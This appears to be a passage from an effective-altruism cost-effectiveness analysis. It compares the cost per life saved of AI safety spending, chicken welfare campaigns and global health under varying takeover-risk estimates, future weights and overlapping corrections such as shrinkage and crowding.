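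AI stays ahead of animal welfare after any one of these corrections and falls behind after any two, though it remains within a factor of ten of animal welfare. Global health moves ahead of AI only after all three. If future generations are worth 100 times the present one, AI stays 1.9 times ahead of animal welfare even with both the lower risk and the higher spending, so of the three pairs of corrections, only the two that drop the far future put animal welfare first.

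Scoring a specific project has a larger effect. If AI work reduces risk by 0.2 basis points per billion dollars, it costs $6,250 per present life, or about $570 per life-equivalent with a future weight of ten. Animal welfare then ranks slightly ahead of AI, which is still eight times as cost-effective as global health. If the donor also gives the far future no weight, global health is 1.4 times as cost-effective as AI.

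### The same calculation with 2026 inputs

Larger or more recent surveys give higher risks than Froolow's 1.6%. The next table uses their medians and keeps the tenfold rise in spending. That rise matches today's $2.5 billion of dedicated spending if Lifland's estimate was based on about $250 million a year, but the $250 million is a guess. The table treats every catastrophe as if it killed everyone.

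The estimate for global health stays at $4,500 per life, in the middle of GiveWell's recent range. With a low weight for hens, Duffy estimated that chicken campaigns were 3.8 times as cost-effective as malaria nets; with Rethink Priorities' weight, they were 59 times as cost-effective. Dividing $4,500 by those ratios gives chicken campaigns an equivalent cost of about $1,200 and $76 per life, respectively.

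| Median risk | Cost per present life | Future weight to match global health | To match chickens, low weight | To match chickens, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (AI safety specialists) | $1,500 | None | 0.3 | 19 |
| 10% (expert panel, rapid progress) | $3,750 | None | 2 | 48 |
| 5% (AI researchers, 2023) | $7,500 | 0.7 | 5 | 98 |
| 2% (expert panel, slow progress) | $18,750 | 3 | 15 | 250 |

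*The future weight is the value of all later generations together, as a multiple of the present one.*

The survey of AI researchers gives a case where two corrections change the order only in combination. With the researchers' mean risk of 14.4% and the higher spending, AI work saves a present life for $2,600. With their median of 5% and the old spending, it saves one for $750. Both are less than global health costs per life saved, but with the median and the higher spending together, the cost of AI work rises to $7,500 and global health is ahead.

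Counting all of the AI companies' reliability work as safety spending would multiply the costs in the table by another factor of five. Even at a risk of 25%, AI safety work would then cost $7,500 per present life saved and would need a future weight of 0.7 to match global health.

Another possible change is to assume fewer deaths per takeover. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill put the chance that humanity survives an AI takeover, at least until 2100, above 50% and perhaps at 80% or more. Humanity could survive even if billions of people died, so his estimate doesn't translate directly into lives. But if four in five takeovers left nearly everyone alive, the cost per present life saved would also rise fivefold.

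For a donor who values the future, the same change matters much less, because a takeover could ruin the future without killing anyone. If future generations are worth ten times the present one, the average loss would fall only from 11 times the value of the present generation to 10.2. The effect of this correction therefore depends on whether the donor has already excluded the far future from the estimate.

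### How combined corrections can go too far

Multiplying corrections together is valid only if each removes a separate error, but some overlap. Medians and shrinkage, for example, both penalise uncertainty. Suppose a cause has a median estimate of 100 units of good per dollar, with an error of one power of ten. Its mean is about 1,400. With a prior centred on one unit and a spread of one power of ten, shrinkage lowers the mean to 38. Taking the median of the result lowers the estimate to 10. A donor who ranks by expected value should use the mean of 38, because shrinkage has already allowed for the error.

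Shrinkage can also overlap with the spending recount. In the earlier example with invented numbers, shrinkage cut AI's lead over global health from 100 times to about three. Dividing that lead by ten to account for extra spending would make AI about a third as cost-effective as global health. But if the original estimate left out that spending, the donor should correct the estimate first and then shrink it. The correction lowers the AI estimate from 3 to 2 on the logarithmic scale. Because the estimate gets only a fifth of the weight, the updated score drops by 0.2, and AI remains about twice as cost-effective as global health.

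A project estimate may already allow for crowding. The AI programme in the 2023 model costs at least $8 billion and has only a 2.7% chance of changing the risk, and that chance may be low partly because extra money adds little at that scale. Dividing the programme's 0.2-basis-point risk reduction by ten to correct for crowding would raise the cost per present life from $6,250 to $62,500. That correction is justified only if the model's inputs describe a much less crowded field than today's.

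The 1.6% figure also leaves out deliberate misuse, which was part of the 10% it replaces. If misuse added another 1.6% and money reduced that risk just as easily, the combined cost would fall from $23,400 to $11,700.

The largest overcorrection comes from applying these changes to AI alone. Cautious forecasters also give lower risks for pandemics, and making the same change to both estimates would leave AI ahead. On Lifland's numbers, pandemic work costs $1,000 per present life saved, so lowering only the AI risk to 1.6% would make pandemic work look more than twice as cost-effective as AI work.

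Animal welfare would also look worse. In the earlier examples, using the median moral weight of a hen divided the value of helping hens by five, and counting some investment in plant-based meat divided the value of an extra dollar by 3.5. Together, they would raise the cost of animal welfare from $450 to about $7,900 per life-equivalent. AI, at $23,400, would then cost three times as much as animal welfare instead of 52 times as much. For global health, GiveWell's lower standard for grants suggests that the next life costs about a third more to save, or $6,000 instead of $4,500, so AI would cost about four times as much as global health.
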